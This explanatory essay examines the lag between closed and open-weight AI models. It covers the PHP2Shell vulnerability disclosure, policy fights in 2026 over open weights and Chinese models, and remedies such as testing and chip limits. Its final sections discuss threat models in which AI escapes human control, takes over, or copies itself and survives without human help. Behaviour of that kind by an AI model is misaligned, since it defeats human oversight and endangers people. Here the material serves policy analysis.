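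In August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used AI to build working attacks. They worked through Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models withheld from the public (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*). Everyone involved tried to keep the PHP flaws secret until the fixes were ready. That took between 51 and 81 days, depending on when in August the researchers found the flaws.

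The secrecy failed near the end. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The software company Chainguard released its own fixes early, and its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports are unreliable.

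Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attackers became much more active soon after the official release of the fix, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Meanwhile, website operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. Some took their sites offline as a precaution.

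Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that no wave of mass hacks followed. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The absence of mass hacks can't settle that question, because the precautions may have prevented them.

OpenAI says that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did, and the dates mostly support this. Early access gave the maintainers enough time to write a fix, but website operators still had to install it while attackers were already trying to use the flaws. The longest delay came earlier, during the two years when the maintainers couldn't agree on a solution. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation now wants companies that run on PHP to pay for its security.

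The case also suggests that maintainers can't safely set aside a flaw just because nobody knows how to exploit it. A better model may find a way, so each time one comes out, maintainers may need to review the bugs they had judged harmless.

### How much can defenders fix in four months?

How well defenders use the lag between closed and open-weight models depends on how soon they get access to the closed model and how quickly they fix the flaws it finds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and an open-weight model can find the same flaws 120 days later. Defenders get access to the closed model after 30 days and fix five flaws a day. By the time attackers can download the open-weight model, defenders have fixed 450 flaws and 550 remain.

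| What changes | Days available | Fixes per day | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 5 | 550 |
| Defenders get access immediately | 120 | 5 | 400 |
| The open-weight model arrives 60 days later | 150 | 5 | 250 |
| Defenders work twice as fast | 90 | 10 | 100 |

With these numbers, doubling the speed of repairs helps more than adding two months to the lag. The example is too optimistic in treating a flaw as harmless once somebody has written a fix. Many servers stay exposed after that, as they did in the PHP case.

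Biological attacks may be much harder to defend against. Amodei worries that capable models could help people turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly and with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Defenders would then achieve little in four or even six months. Measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA would have to be in place before models can give such help.

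### What the companies asked for in July 2026

Four days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the American government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. In 2025, officials considered putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have effectively cut off American access to their models without a licence. They also considered making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked both ideas.

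On 24 July Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared an open letter from 25 companies, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). The signatories conceded that developers lose control of weights after publishing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers will use anyway. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to avoid premature restrictions and to expand access to compute for startups and researchers.

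Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX signed later, as the longer list in Microsoft's copy of the letter (2026) shows, but Anthropic did not sign.

Amodei answered on 27 July, in a statement published by Anthropic, that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, which he considers a public good when they lack dangerous abilities. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, who probably don't operate as legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also disputed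 the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely that attackers would benefit more.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", and the company signed a letter that defends distillation as an ordinary technique. But Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that OpenAI has also warned against distillation. The two positions are compatible because the letter objects to unlawful copying, but the signatories never defined which distillation is lawful. A spokesperson said that advances in Chinese open-weight models were "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework, which OpenAI hadn't described in detail.

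The companies may have asked for more in private. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, says OpenAI and Anthropic pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. That doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, because limits on chips and distillation also restrict Chinese rivals. But an unnamed source told Axios that leading labs or their allies had proposed a ban on open-source models to the administration every three to five months.

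All the parties had something to gain.

| Party | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Limit chips and distillation, test all capable models | A longer lead over cheaper rivals, with a share sale approaching |
| OpenAI | Keep open models, within a national framework | A longer lead, and fewer government delays to its own releases |
| Nvidia | No ban | More customers for its chips while the frontier labs design their own |
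| Replit, which builds products on other companies' models | No ban | Lower prices and more choice |
| Academic researchers | Keep open models available | Models they can study and modify |

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that narrow interests have kept the debate shallow. Artzi is a Cornell professor whose research depends on open models, and also works for Google DeepMind. Artzi thinks one neglected question is who will pay for training. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but they can't supply the chips and energy to train a large model. If the accusations of distillation are true, open-weight developers rely partly on spending by the closed labs.

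Self-interest doesn't make any of these arguments wrong. Amodei's case against a ban deserves some extra weight because a ban would probably have helped Anthropic's sales. His case for limits on chips and distillation should be judged on its evidence, since Anthropic would profit from both.

### What the government decided

The administration backed away from a ban after the technology companies objected, according to The Decoder, and turned to making American models more competitive. In June, an interagency panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing.

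It also chose a voluntary system of safety reviews. An executive order in June had ruled out mandatory licensing, and in August officials showed companies a framework for giving the government 30 days' access to new models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials kept the text secret but told companies they might later extend the framework to open-weight models.

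The government therefore reviews only the models that a developer could still withdraw. One practical reason to exempt the rest is that a voluntary scheme would be unlikely to attract Moonshot. One source told Axios that companies take part to stay in the government's good graces, and "China doesn't care about that". But the exemption also covers Meta and Amazon, which might well have cooperated.

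Congress has concentrated on which models the government uses. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a House bill that would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A Senate proposal would stop the Defense Department from using models substantially derived from Chinese ones. Neither had become law by mid-October. Such rules might protect the agencies from hidden weaknesses in the models, but they wouldn't keep the weights from attackers. They would also push government contractors towards American models, including closed ones.

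In November the Trump administration tightened its chip controls, which had let Chinese companies rent American chips in foreign data centers. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that data centers abroad must now identify the end users when they serve companies from China and several other countries. Chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, need additional licences because buyers might pass the chips on. Days earlier, Huang had resigned from Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

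### More time, or a stronger reason to race?

Some of these remedies lengthen the lag, while others help people use it better. The remedies also differ in how they affect the labs' incentive to race.

| Remedy | Time to prepare | Incentive to race |
|---|---|---|
| Test every capable model | Longer, if developers withhold models that fail | Weaker, if all rivals face the same delay |
| Release models in stages | Defenders start earlier | Little change, unless the delay costs sales |
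| Limit chips and distillation | Longer, where followers depend on them | Probably stronger, because each lead earns more |
| Strengthen public defences | The same, but people achieve more in it | Little direct effect |

The effects of testing depend heavily on which developers it covers. Suppose a lab has a four-month sales lead over free open-weight models, and a 30-day review delays only closed models. A follower that works independently keeps its schedule, so the lab's lead falls to three months. If the review also delays open-weight models by 30 days, the lead stays at four months and the lab isn't penalized for cooperating. Even under the closed-only rule, defenders have four months to prepare if they get access when the review starts. They may have to wait under the American framework, which gives the government access before other trusted partners, according to A&O Shearman's *White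 House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026).

The framework might also slow research slightly, because it limits employees' access to a model during review. But officials encouraged companies to submit models close to public release, when a lab may already have used the model in its research for months.

If a model fails a test, a closed lab can add monitoring and release it anyway, but an open-weight developer has to change the model itself or keep it private. The developer could, for example, leave dangerous virology out of the training data. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay from 2025, guesses that such measures might cut the risk of biological attacks only to a half or a third of what it would otherwise be, because attackers could still fine-tune the knowledge back in. Amodei also mentions early research on training models in separable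 modules.

The tests would have to apply worldwide, because if one developer refuses them and publishes its weights, people everywhere can download them. Amodei thinks that even the Chinese government might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, because it has as much to fear from them as anyone else.

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach in which developers open a model only after they have credible evidence that its risks are manageable. OpenAI has already released a closed model, GPT-5.6, in stages. Under government pressure, it first offered the model only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default.

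Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a trade that would also address the antitrust problem. Labs would get legal protection to cooperate on security in exchange for publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk tests. Defenders would then know when to expect the weights. But if labs published models a year behind their best and Chinese developers stayed four months behind, the schedule wouldn't change how soon attackers get a dangerous ability.

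Chip limits face a similar problem because some open-weight developers are American. On Raschka's index in early December, Amazon's Ergo trailed the best closed models by 84 days more than Kimi K3.1 Pro did. By that measure, defenders would have gained at most 84 days if no Chinese developer had ever published weights. That is a substantial gain for software, but chip limits would be unlikely to achieve all of it. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 essay, cites an argument that earlier controls spurred Chinese developers to become more efficient.

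Labs can act against distillation without waiting for a law. Zhou describes a new Anthropic system that detects attempts to copy a model's abilities in bulk and wrongly flags less than 0.1% of harmless activity, which could still mean almost 1,000 of every million harmless cases. Anthropic also charges for some malicious requests even when it returns nothing useful. Supporters of open models told Axios that the government could end up restricting independently built models if it treats distillation as theft.

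Limits on chips and distillation give more time to prepare, but they also lengthen a frontier lab's lead over open-weight models, which makes each new model more profitable. The lab could spend the extra time on safety, but its closest rivals are other American labs, which these limits don't slow down. Without an agreement among the American labs, the extra profit may fund a faster race.

Public defences avoid this trade-off because they work no matter who built the model. The June order directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity and to expand state and local authorities' access to defensive tools, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The 2025 essay estimates that better screening of DNA orders, including serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from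 amateurs using AI to make biological weapons. Screening would no longer remove most of that risk once AI can help design new weapons.

### What people would lose without open weights

Outside researchers can retrain an open-weight model however they like, remove its refusals to see what it can do, and examine its internal workings. Closed labs rarely allow this with their own models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

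Open-weight models also help defenders, especially those whom no lab selects for early access. The PHP researchers did their work with closed models, but only because OpenAI gave them access. The American government hasn't said which "trusted partners" will get the most powerful models first. A small software project that isn't chosen can still use any model it can download, though it gets that model no earlier than attackers do.

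Open weights also lower prices because hosts compete, and they make it harder for a few companies to decide who may use advanced AI and for what. The February 2026 essay mostly warns about open models, but it calls them an important public good for this reason and doesn't support regulating them today.

The essay warns that safeguards for closed models don't carry over to open ones. Some forecasters reply that closed models will be so far ahead that their owners can find and stop anyone misusing an older open-weight model. The essay objects that this would require worldwide surveillance of AI users, which no country could set up alone or within a few months. It also argues that models can already give some help with biological weapons, while the superintelligent models that would defend against misuse don't exist yet.

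### Could open weights make AI easier to control?

The 2025 essay argues that some open-weight models might do more good than harm even if they can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that publishing such weights would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a very large pandemic. This is equivalent to adding a 0.33% chance each year of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people by the essay's figure.

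The essay weighs this against its estimate of a roughly 30% chance that AI escapes human control and takes over. Open weights could reduce that chance by helping outside researchers study AI safety and by showing the public what AI can do. The essay adds, more speculatively, that they might slow frontier development by reducing the largest labs' profits.

The author expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, counting takeover and other causes, which is about 1.6 billion people. One year's 100,000 deaths are 0.006% of that. Publishing the weights would save lives overall if each year of open access reduced the larger toll by more than 0.006%. But open access could easily raise the toll by that much instead, for instance by helping more developers build dangerous systems. Nobody can measure either effect that precisely, and the author admits that the essay doesn't fully justify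 its estimate of the benefit.

The essay doesn't recommend publishing such models, and calls it aggressive for a company to do so on its own authority. It advises people who worry most about losing control of AI not to campaign against open weights at this level of ability. The case for openness would also be weaker if labs gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

The author thinks the argument probably stops holding once models can speed up progress in AI methods by about half, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Releasing weights would then spread the ability to build stronger AI, or the released models could themselves escape. The author is less certain about models that greatly speed up research on biological weapons, but thinks open release would probably be harmful there too. Publishing a model would also be a mistake if it revealed important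 training methods that rivals didn't know.

METR's findings suggest that Anthropic may already have passed the threshold for AI research. If it has, and open-weight developers stay four to six months behind, they could release models with similar ability in the first half of 2027. Google's report on its own research suggests that the threshold could be further away.
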